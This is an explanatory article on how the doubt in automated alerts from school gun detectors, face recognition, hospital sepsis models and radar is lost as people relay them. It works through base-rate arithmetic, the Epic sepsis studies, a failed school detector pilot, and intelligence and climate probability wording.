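# How machine uncertainty gets lost as alerts pass through human institutions

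## What an alert says and who passes it on

An alert is a message from an automated system that something may need attention. Schools buy software that scans camera images for guns, and police forces run photographs of unknown people through face-recognition programs. Hospitals use programs that check pulse and blood pressure for signs that a patient is getting worse, and air-defence units use radar software to identify incoming missiles. Their alerts are guesses, which usually come with a number and often with a condition on their use, such as "investigative lead only" on a face match. An alert then passes through several people before anyone acts, and the last of them may hear only that there is a gun in the corridor.

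A sensible person responds differently to "there may be a gun" than to "there is a gun". Most of the ideas needed to describe how the first statement becomes the second are older than the machines that issue the alerts. Some come from statistics, and the central one comes from a 1958 book on how organisations work.

### From a sensor reading to an alert

A detector starts from a sensor reading, such as the pixels of a video frame, a heart rate or a radar echo. Software compares the reading with patterns it extracted earlier from labelled examples, such as images with and without guns, and gives its output a numerical score. Suppose a frame of a boy carrying a folded umbrella gets a score of 0.71 for "gun". This means a 71 per cent chance of a gun only if the system is well calibrated, so that about 71 per cent of the frames scoring near 0.71 contain guns. Face-recognition programs produce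 a similarity score, which shows how alike two face images are by the algorithm's measure. Strangers can look very alike, and a larger collection of photographs is more likely to contain a stranger who resembles the person being searched for.

Some systems also recommend an action. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) models how an organisation might decide when to let an AI system make decisions. The paper separates the probabilities a system assigns to what is going on, the action it recommends, and the confidence it reports in itself, because they serve different purposes. It does not treat reported confidence as a reason for trust. If a screen shows "LOCK DOWN – 94%", the reader cannot tell whether 94% is the probability that there is a gun or the system's confidence in its advice.

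Nobody can look at every score, so someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system sends an alert. The umbrella triggers an alert at a threshold of 0.70 but not at 0.75. A false positive is an alert sent when no real event occurred, and a false negative is a real event for which the system sent no alert. Lowering the threshold catches more guns but also flags more umbrellas, and raising it does the reverse. Developers need a better detector or better data to reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

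Choosing a threshold therefore means judging which mistake is worse, and somebody, perhaps a vendor's engineer or a hospital committee, made that judgement long before the alert went out. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, a theoretical paper on how organisations come to approve decisions, Hill (2026) similarly argues that where a decision runs automatically, an executive may have exercised the real authority earlier, by approving the thresholds. The nurse or officer who receives the alert had no part in setting the threshold and may not know what it is.

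How much an alert is worth also depends on the base rate, the share of examined cases in which the thing looked for is present. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless pass in 1,000. At a school where 2,000 pupils each walk past the camera five times a day, it sends about ten false alerts a day, or 1,800 in a 180-day school year, though the school may go a decade without a single gun. At a checkpoint where one person in 100 carries a gun, the same detector again sends about ten false alerts in 10,000 passes, but if it catches 90 of the 100 guns, nine alerts in ten are true. The software and the message on the screen are the same in both places, but the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is different, and alerts seldom show it.

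### The alert chain

An alert chain is the sequence of people and systems that an alert passes through before someone acts. In its general form, a system produces the alert, a reviewer looks at it, a relayer passes it on, someone acts, and a record of the event remains. The table shows who or what typically fills each of these five places.

| Place in the chain | School | Police force | Hospital ward | Air-defence unit |
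|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Software that scans camera images for guns | Face-recognition search of a photograph database | Program that combines vital signs and laboratory results | Radar and the software that classifies what it picks up |
| Reviewer | Operator at a monitoring centre | Analyst who compares the two faces | Nurse responsible for the patient | Operator at the radar console |
| Relayer | Security manager, then an emergency dispatcher | Supervisor who forwards the name | Senior nurse who calls the doctor | Officer who reports to the command post |
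| Person who acts | Patrol officer | Detective who seeks an arrest | Doctor who orders treatment | Commander with authority to fire |
| Record | Dispatch log and incident report | Case file | Patient's chart | Log of tracks and orders |

Real chains don't always have a separate person in each place. A small school may have no reviewer, a nurse on a night shift may fill three of the places alone, and an organisation may use a language model as the relayer, to condense a log for the next shift. The settings also differ in how easily the person who acts can go back to the evidence. A doctor can go and look at the patient, but a patrol officer on the way to a school has only a sentence from the radio, and an air-defence commander may have very little time to ask for more.

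The reviewer sees the image and perhaps the score. The relayer gets the reviewer's verdict, and the person who acts gets the relayer's wording of it, so outside the hospital the person who can do the most harm often has the least evidence. The record comes last in the table, but a prosecutor, a doctor on the next shift or an engineer retraining the detector may start from it. If the entry reads "gun detected", they may have no way to recover the score of 0.71.

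### Uncertainty absorption

At these handovers, someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and then passes on the inference without the evidence. The organisation theorists March and Simon (1993) called this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations*, first published in 1958.

Their argument begins with where information enters an organisation. The salesperson hears the customers and the machinist sees the machine, but everyone else depends on reports. A recipient can check whether a report is internally consistent and whether it agrees with other reports, but a false report can pass both checks. Beyond that, the recipient has to accept or reject the message more or less as it stands, based on confidence in the sender and some knowledge of the sender's biases. A dispatcher who hears "armed male, east corridor" cannot tell whether the reviewer studied the clip for a minute or glanced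 at one blurred frame.

This gives power to whoever does the summarising. People further along still make the decision, but they base it on facts that the summariser chose. Perrow (1973), in *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, drew a general lesson from March and Simon's work. Managers have limited time and information and tend to settle for the first acceptable option, so anyone who controls the premises of their decisions can largely predict what they will do without giving them orders. Perrow lists an organisation's vocabulary among the means of control, because the available words limit what information people can pass on. A reviewer whose screen offers two buttons, "confirm" and "dismiss", has no way to send "probably an umbrella, but I would look". Summarisers can have this power without wanting it. The operator at the monitoring centre may be a junior employee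 with forty clips in the queue, but for a few minutes that operator determines what all the responding police officers believe.

March and Simon also expected absorption to happen closer to the source when the data are complex and the organisation lacks good language for them. That fits automated detection well. Video frames are very complex data, police radio has few words for degrees of doubt, and the earliest absorption happens inside the software, where the threshold turns a score into a yes or a no before any person has seen it. However, March and Simon were writing about the industrial organisations of the 1950s, so applying their theory to detectors extends it. The book's influence does not show whether that extension holds. Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2019), in *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations*, counted more than 29,000 citations by August 2019, and they also recorded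 complaints that the book is too general and its propositions obvious.

Hill gives a narrower account of the same problem and calls it "qualification attrition". In Hill's example, an analyst finds, with moderate confidence, that one option performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. Senior decision-makers are told that analysis has identified the option as optimal. This can happen without anyone being careless, since each summary can be reasonable by itself. Hill offers no data on how often it happens, but the paper distinguishes shortening a message from removing its conditions, which March and Simon's term blurs. The distinction matters because a one-line summary can include every important condition, and readers can miss those conditions in a forty-page report.

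The distinction matters because organisations have good reasons to absorb uncertainty. An organisation in which every message carried all its evidence would never get round to acting. Simon later wrote, in a 1971 passage reproduced in *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention* (2015), that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". According to *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), uncertainty also makes decisions slower and less accurate. Delay then adds to the uncertainty because, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) observes, the information behind a decision goes out of date while people deliberate. Absorbing uncertainty also helps people coordinate. Six officers arriving at a school need a shared picture of the situation, even an imperfect one, more than they need six separate estimates of the chance of a gun.

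Some evidence has to be left out when an alert is passed on, so the question is which parts the next person needs. Pate-Cornell, in *Uncertainties, intelligence, and risk management*, recommends simplifying messages where appropriate but warns against presenting the likeliest hypothesis as certain. A message such as "possible gun, one blurred frame, nobody has seen it in person" follows both pieces of advice and takes about four seconds to say. Cohen and Grinberg, in *A framework for heuristic reasoning about uncertainty*, developed a similar approach for reasoning programs. Their software attaches to each hypothesis a record of the reasons for believing or disbelieving it and has rules for carrying those records over to later inferences. They compare this to a bureaucracy, where work moves to the next stage only with an official's endorsement.

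### Five ways in which doubt disappears

Uncertainty is first lost when an alert shows that a score passed the threshold but leaves out the score itself. For example, if a monitoring program with a threshold of 0.60 scores one patient 0.61 and another 0.98, the nurse's phone shows the same red banner for both, so the nurse cannot tell from the alerts whom to visit first. A third patient, who scores 0.59, triggers no alert.

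People then reword the message in ways that strengthen the claim. *The reviewer types "possible handgun", the security manager reports "a student with a handgun", and the dispatcher broadcasts "armed student".* Each change is small, and each speaker is trying to be brief. Words such as "possible" are the easiest to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them.

A relayer can also repeat the claim exactly but leave out a caveat, a condition or limit attached to the alert. *An analyst sends a detective a name marked "lead only, not an identification", and the detective copies the name into the case summary without the note.* Habit makes such omissions more likely. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) describes a circle in which organisations don't take assessments of uncertainty seriously when making decisions, so staff see little reason to make them carefully,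 and careless assessments are hardly worth using. A caveat printed in identical words on every alert soon becomes part of this circle, because it tells the reader nothing about that particular alert.

People may also mistake a repeated report for a second source. *A commander hears of an incoming missile from the radar post and again from headquarters, and treats the report as confirmed, although headquarters was only repeating the radar post's report.* Unlike the other four losses, which remove doubt from a message, this one adds unwarranted confidence. Hill notes that several outputs can appear to corroborate one another while repeating a shared premise, and that adding contributors need not add independence, because different systems may reuse the same data. Two programs that read the same camera feed can both misread the same shadow. Independent corroboration requires further evidence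 that does not come from the alert, such as the account of a teacher who has seen the boy.

Finally, a cancellation, the later message that an alert was judged false, may not reach everyone who received the alert. *The reviewer recognises the umbrella and tells the head teacher, but nobody tells the officers already driving to the school.* People forward alerts, so the person who cancels one often does not know who has a copy. People also pass on an alert more urgently than its correction. A cancellation is also a judgement that can be wrong, and people can leave out any doubt about it when they pass it on.

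### Acting on a false alert, ignoring a true one

The obvious result is that someone acts on a false alert. For example, police point guns at a child with an umbrella, or an air-defense battery fires at an airliner. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, makes this error more likely.

The same losses also lead people to ignore true alerts. Staff who have answered a hundred alerts worded as facts and found nothing learn to trust alerts less. They respond more slowly or not at all, which researchers call alarm fatigue. Without the score, they have to distrust every alert equally, so a patient scored at 0.98 waits as long as one scored at 0.61.

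Simple ways to reduce one kind of error tend to increase the other. A higher threshold or a demand for confirmation protects a child carrying an umbrella but delays the response to a real gun. A rule that staff must treat every alert as real speeds up that response but puts the child at risk. When people pass on the uncertainty along with the alert, the recipient has options between these two. An officer who knows that the alert rests on one blurred frame can hurry to the school and still look at the child's hands before drawing a weapon.

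## Working out how likely an alert is to be true

An organisation can estimate what its alerts will be worth before anyone receives one. The calculation needs the base rate, or how common real events are among the cases examined, and two numbers that describe the detector. Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alert, so a detector with a sensitivity of 95% misses one gun in 20. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert anyway. Together the three give the positive predictive value:

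Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The first product is the share of all cases that produce true alerts. The second is the share that produce false ones, so the formula divides true alerts by all alerts. A vendor can at least roughly measure sensitivity and the false positive rate in a laboratory, but the buyer has to estimate the base rate for the site.

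### An invented school district

Suppose a system examines 1,000,000 objects a day across a large school district, and one of them is a gun. The system has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of one in 100,000. A reviewer checks every alert and passes on 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The table shows the results for an average day.

| Stage | Guns | Harmless objects | Chance that it is a gun |
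|---|---|---|---|
| System examines the object | 1 | 999,999 | 0.0001% |
| System sends an alert | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |
| Reviewer passes the alert on | 0.90 | 1 | 47% |
| Reviewer rejects the alert | 0.05 | 9 | 0.5% |

About ten of the detector's eleven daily alerts are false, even though one mistake in 100,000 sounds like an excellent error rate. The reviewer filters out many of these, but an alert that passes review is still slightly more likely to be false than true, which a dispatcher who hears "confirmed" would not guess. About one in 190 rejected alerts shows a real gun, and the software and the reviewer together miss roughly one gun in ten.

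Most districts also see far fewer than one gun a day. If a gun turned up once every 1,000 days and nothing else changed, about one alert in 10,500 would be true before review and about one in 1,100 after.

The 47% depends on the assumption that the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's. If the district measured the reviewer's 10% error rate on ordinary pictures of harmless objects, that rate applies to alerts only if an umbrella that triggered an alert is no more likely than any other umbrella to fool a person. That is doubtful, because the software picks out the objects that look most like guns, often in the worst frames. If the reviewer passes half of the false alerts, the chance that a passed alert is true drops to 15%. If the reviewer passes 95% of the false alerts, the same share as of the true ones, the chance is 9%, as it was before the review. The district can avoid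 the assumption by measuring the reviewer's error rate on the system's own false alerts.

The same problem makes a second reviewer less useful. If both people look at the same blurred frame, they will tend to make the same mistake, and most of the benefit is lost. A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise the 47% to about 90% only if the two people's errors were independent.

### Testing whether a score is a probability

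The formula gives one figure for all alerts, whereas a calibrated score would give one for each. To test calibration, an evaluator collects past cases with known outcomes, groups them by score and counts the real events in each group. Of 200 frames scoring close to 0.70, about 140 should contain guns. If only 30 do, the system is badly overconfident in that range, even if it is accurate elsewhere. Evaluators usually show the results for each group in a calibration plot. They may also compute an overall ratio of observed to predicted events.

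Calibration is different from ranking. If a developer halved every score, the cases would stay in the same order, but the scores would no longer match the frequencies. The most widely quoted measure of a medical prediction model, the area under the curve (AUC), measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect ranking. A high AUC doesn't show that the scores are accurate probabilities.

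Scores calibrated on the developer's data can be wrong at a new site, even when the software works exactly as before. Suppose the system that scored the frame 0.71 for "gun" was calibrated on footage in which one frame in ten showed a gun. At a site where one frame in 100 shows a gun and everything else is the same, a frame with that score has only about an 18% chance of showing one. In practice other things change too, such as the camera angle or how often nurses order blood tests.

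A Dutch model for spotting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, ranked patients well but was poorly calibrated. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a test on 440 patients at a teaching hospital that had not supplied the original data. The model's two versions scored 0.80 and 0.84 on AUC-type measures of ranking. But 1.4 to 1.5 times as many patients had sepsis as they predicted, so a doctor who took the percentages literally would have underestimated the danger.

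A hospital with plenty of sepsis cases can correct such an error by refitting the scores to its own records, but a school can't do the same for guns because it may never have had one. Staff can carry dummy weapons past the sensor, but they choose how many to carry, so the school can't use these tests to estimate how often real guns appear.

### Why a similarity score is not a probability

Face-recognition scores are even harder to interpret. The program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are, on a scale that its developer chose. Police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida man, after a face search produced a "93% match". That figure was a score of this kind and did not mean there was a 93% chance that the picture showed Dillon. To turn a score into a probability, an analyst would need to know how often two pictures of the same person score that high,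 how often pictures of two different people do, and how likely it was before the search that the database included the right person.

The chance that the database contains the person sought is often unknown, and it can matter more than the program's error rates. A search of 1,000,000 photographs, using a threshold that a stranger reaches once in 100,000 comparisons, will return about ten strangers. If the person sought is in the database, the search will probably return them too. If not, every candidate is wrong, though the list looks much the same. Many programs return the closest faces however poor the resemblance, so an analyst who sets out to pick the best candidate will pick a lookalike when the correct answer is to reject them all.

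### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals offer the best evidence on how alerts perform outside the laboratory, because they eventually learn what was wrong with most patients. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an external validation, a test on patients whose data the developer had not used.

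The study covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan's academic health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, about 7%. At a threshold of 6, the model sent alerts in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, but still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight such patients, on average, to find one case. If they had picked patients at random, they would have had to examine 15. The model also flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group a warning could have helped most.

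Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team measured 0.63. Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that this taught the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already noticed. Singh called Epic's definition imprecise but did not call its analysis wrong. An alert's positive predictive value also depends on how the condition is defined.

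Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. The 2021 results are now mostly out of date, but some organisations still use the original version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. The study followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems after each had switched to a locally tuned version 2. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found, for each site, the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

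| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 is clearly better than the original, which had a positive predictive value of 7 to 14% when it ran silently at the same four sites. But alert thresholds and results differed between sites. A patient who scored 30 would have triggered an alert in Michigan and Oregon, but not at Emory in Georgia or MetroHealth in Ohio. MetroHealth had the best AUC and a third of Oregon's false positive rate, yet its alerts were less often true because sepsis was much rarer there. A hospital that chose a model by its AUC would not anticipate this, which is why *Transforming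 sepsis management*, a 2025 review of AI for sepsis, calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value at the thresholds clinicians would use.

The 60% sensitivity also somewhat overstates the system's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. In Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues also acknowledge a possible bias in the outcomes. Their definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

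How often an alert is true also depends on what counts as one alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The model ran in silent mode, so no clinician saw its scores. Judging each stay by its highest relevant score gave a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The second figure is closer to a nurse's experience, because the phone buzzes repeatedly for the same patient.

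Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals mute repeat alerts, because they found that muting them for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour muting, the hourly AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suspect that early false alerts had muted later ones closer to the onset of sepsis. They studied an untuned model at one health system, so another hospital might see a smaller effect, but it should check before turning muting on.

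Their breakdown by age shows that the base rate alone can mislead. Alerts about patients over 69 were true less often than alerts about those under 34 (14% against 23%), even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. This was because the model wrongly flagged nearly a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis, but fewer than one in 100 of the younger patients without it. An average for the whole hospital hides this difference, so a ward for the elderly would need its own figure.

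*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of Epic's sepsis model and four other Epic models, which predict outcomes such as readmissions and missed appointments. It found lower and more variable AUCs than Epic had reported.

A sepsis alert with a positive predictive value of 13% can still be useful. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality, and a nurse can take a second look at the roughly eight patients flagged for each true case with little effort. An alert with the same predictive value would be a very poor reason to send armed officers into a classroom.

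### The Hempfield pilot

Schools have far less evidence to go on. In December 2025 Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania installed Wi-AI sensors at five doorways. The system looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. Reese (2025) reported in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* that Skip Smith, chief executive of the system's maker, CurvePoint, cited laboratory tests with 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate. Smith also said that a real school might present weapons or hiding places that the system had not yet learned.

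Smith called these "great numbers" in CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security*, but at a high school where 1,000 students arrive each morning, a 4% false positive rate means 40 false alerts before the first lesson, or 7,200 in a school year. If one student a year brought in a gun, the formula gives about one true alert in 7,600. These figures assume the 4% applies to each person who walks in, which Smith's public statements did not specify. "Accuracy" was also vague. It might mean sensitivity or the share of all verdicts that are correct. Under the second definition, a system that never sent an alert would be more than 99.9% accurate.

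By November 2026 the school had switched the system off. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes many false positives, in which the software mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI its main security system. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much."

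Smith replied that Hempfield had been a site for testing and evaluation, "rather than an operational deployment", and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". CurvePoint was not supporting live use anywhere and had no date for starting. The district will get a refund, and Holtzman said the district was open to testing the technology again. For now it relies on its walk-through detectors.

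Smith's first point is fair, because a pilot exists to find such problems, and this one found them before the school depended on the system. His second is weaker, since binders and water bottles are normal in a school. Holtzman's remark doesn't include the number of alerts or the number of people scanned, so another district can't tell from it whether Wi-AI came close to its 4% or missed it by a wide margin. The arithmetic shows that the school might have switched it off either way.

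### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer should first ask for alert counts from its own site. The simplest way to get them is a silent trial like the one in Boston, in which the system runs normally but nobody acts on its output. For each entrance or ward, the vendor should provide the number of alerts per day, the number of people or objects examined, the threshold, and the date of every change to the threshold or software. A week or two of ordinary school days is enough to show whether staff would face two false alerts a day or 40.

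Figures from neighbouring schools would help, but they can be hard to find. The Maryland Center for School Safety (2025) is running a two-year state study of weapon detection in middle and high schools, but its published reports leave out information about individual schools because state law protects it. A district may therefore need to require the vendor to put it in touch with current and former customers.

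Counting alerts reveals little about how often they are true unless someone records what each one turned out to be, using categories that the buyer and vendor agree on in advance. A toy gun could count as a true alert or a false one, and so could a police officer's holstered pistol. Alerts that nobody followed up need their own category, because a vendor could make a poor detector look good by counting them as true. The buyer should hold the log, and someone with no stake in the sale should check a sample of it. CurvePoint had no independent audit when StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons* appeared. In that article, Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, challenged the company to pay for one and publish the data.

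Missed events are the hardest to count, since a miss produces no alert to investigate. A school can test for them by having staff carry inert weapons past the sensors, in bags and under coats, at both busy and quiet times. It needs many of these tests, because even if the system catches all 30 weapons in a trial, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. If it catches 95 of 100, the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Hospitals can do better by searching their records for patients who developed the condition without triggering an alert.

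The tests should cover the whole building, because a detector can only catch what reaches its sensors. StateScoop reports that a camera-based system at a Nashville school missed the handgun used in a fatal shooting in January 2025 because of where the cameras were. A vendor that measures sensitivity only on images containing a visible gun would not count this as a miss.

The tests should also continue until someone finds the weapon. In Ambridge, another Pennsylvania district, a student got a gun past an Evolv scanner. Evolv said in a statement quoted by CBS News that its system had worked as intended and flagged the student's backpack, but that the district had failed to find the gun inside. The vendor would log a success even though the school would log a gun in the building. A buyer needs both records, because searchers may miss guns after too many earlier searches that found only binders.

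Finally, the contract should state what counts as failure and let the buyer leave without paying. CurvePoint offered schools something similar when it invited them to agree on acceptance criteria before going live. A district would do better with two plain numbers than with a poor criterion like "95% accuracy". It could require, for example, no more than two false alerts a week at each entrance and at least 90 of 100 staged guns detected. The system has to meet both at the same threshold, because otherwise the vendor can raise the threshold to pass the first test and lower it to pass the second.

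## Choosing how to state the doubt

Once an organisation knows roughly how often its alerts are true, it has to decide what to put on the screen. In the invented school district, about nine in every 100 unreviewed alerts show a gun. Suppose the object in one alert scored 0.71. The designer could state the doubt about that alert in at least six ways.

| Form | On the screen | What it keeps | What it loses | When it suits |
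|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | "Gun, 0.71" | Which of two alerts the software ranks higher | How often such alerts are true | Staff sorting a queue from one system |
| Calibrated percentage | "9% chance of a gun" | The chance, in a form people can compare with other risks | How much evidence lies behind it | Sites that learn the outcome of most cases, such as hospitals |
| Frequency | "Of the last 100 alerts, 9 showed a gun" | The chance and where the figure came from | What is unusual about this case | Readers without training, if someone keeps a log |
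| Word | "Possible gun" | The fact that there is doubt, even over a radio | How much doubt | Teams that have agreed what a few words mean |
| Colour band | Amber | A rough ranking at a glance | Differences within a band, and the colour itself once someone phones the alert through | Sites with a separate response for each colour |
| Standing caveat | "AI-generated. Verify before acting." | A rule for using any alert | Everything about this alert | Training, and people new to the system |

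The percentage and the frequency express the same number, but the frequency also shows that somebody counted. A school that has never had a gun has none to count, though, so it can only write "of the last 100 alerts, none showed a gun". A tired reader will take that to mean "never", although the true share of alerts that show a gun could still be as high as 3%.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

The study of such wording began with intelligence analysts. In March 1951, US agencies warned in an official estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official,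 whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20. They had approved the phrase without noticing that they disagreed about its meaning.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to fix this with a table. Their first attempt started from 11 phrases and gave each its own odds, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. The second started from the numbers and had five steps between certainty and impossibility: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). Each had a margin of 5 to 12 points either way. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate and ruled out modifiers such as "serious". Kent also warned that readers would pay less attention to "possible" if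 analysts used it for too many trivial things.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the table gave language a bogus precision. Others had their own systems. Aerial photograph interpreters, for example, used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable". Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's essay, Wark found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. The agencies kept returning to the problem, and in January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printing percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a history published by the CIA.

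### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

Well-chosen qualifiers help only if they stay in the text. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies finished a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The CIA released a public version, known as the white paper, one week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later compared the two versions in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

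The white paper cut "We judge that" from the classified sentence "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents", meaning biological weapons. The change to the passage on chemical weapons was subtler. The classified version opened with "we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile", then said that Saddam Hussein "probably" had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents. The white paper kept "probably" but cut the opening admission, so readers were not told how little specific information the agencies had.

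The officer in charge said the cuts came from his instruction to avoid the word "we", which would refer to nobody if the paper came out without a named author. He called the change purely stylistic and thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything beneath it was an assessment. In effect, he was relying on that heading to replace the individual caveats. The committee pointed out that a 1998 white paper on the same subject had used "we" only once and had still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

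The editors also blurred disagreements. Air Force intelligence, which was mainly responsible for analysing drones, thought that Iraq's new drone was too small to be primarily a biological weapon. The white paper left out this dissent and gave the view of "most analysts". The Energy Department's nuclear experts doubted that some aluminium tubes were for a nuclear programme, but the white paper called them "some" specialists. Officials said they kept such disputes out of public documents because Iraq might learn from them which cover stories were believable. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

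Restoring every "we judge" would not have made the estimate right, because a caveat can convey only the doubt its author has. Kerr (2004) recounts in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee also found that the main judgements in the classified version were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports.

### Directive 203

According to the National Intelligence University, the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate led Congress to require in 2004 that evaluators check whether intelligence products "properly caveat" their judgements. The agencies put this into practice in 2007 through Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies. It contains the kind of scale that Kent had wanted:

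| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, the strength of the basis for the judgement. It bars analysts from putting both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Analysts must also give the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information or a gap in knowledge. Alert designers need the same distinction, because a "nine per cent" based on thousands of logged outcomes is much more reliable than one based on a vendor's guess.

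A scale only works among people who share it. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, compared the US scale with the one British defence intelligence was using and found they differed on every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 20 to 45% on the US scale and 15 to 20% on the British one.

The directive's scale also works badly for rare and serious events, which are safer to describe with a count than a word. The scale's term for a 9% chance that an alert shows a gun is "very unlikely," and an officer who hears those words may not bother to go, although most parents would want someone to look. A one-in-7,600 alert, like those the arithmetic predicted for Hempfield, is below the lowest probability on the scale. Kent had noticed, in a milder case, that calling a 30% chance of an important event "improbable" sounds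 more dismissive than the writer intends.

### How readers interpret "very likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, also defines its probability terms. "Very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the terms that way. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the panel's table of definitions with a click. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term, one group the panel's own range and the other a narrower one.

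A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers in the sentence and 17% with them. Printing the numbers reduced the share of readings outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The table that readers could open with one click helped only slightly.

The pattern holds far beyond Illinois. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues surveyed 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers in every sample placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to Budescu's (2016) summary in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, printing a range beside the words raised the share of readers who understood "very likely" as intended from 19% to 37%, a large improvement that still left most readers misunderstanding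 the phrase.

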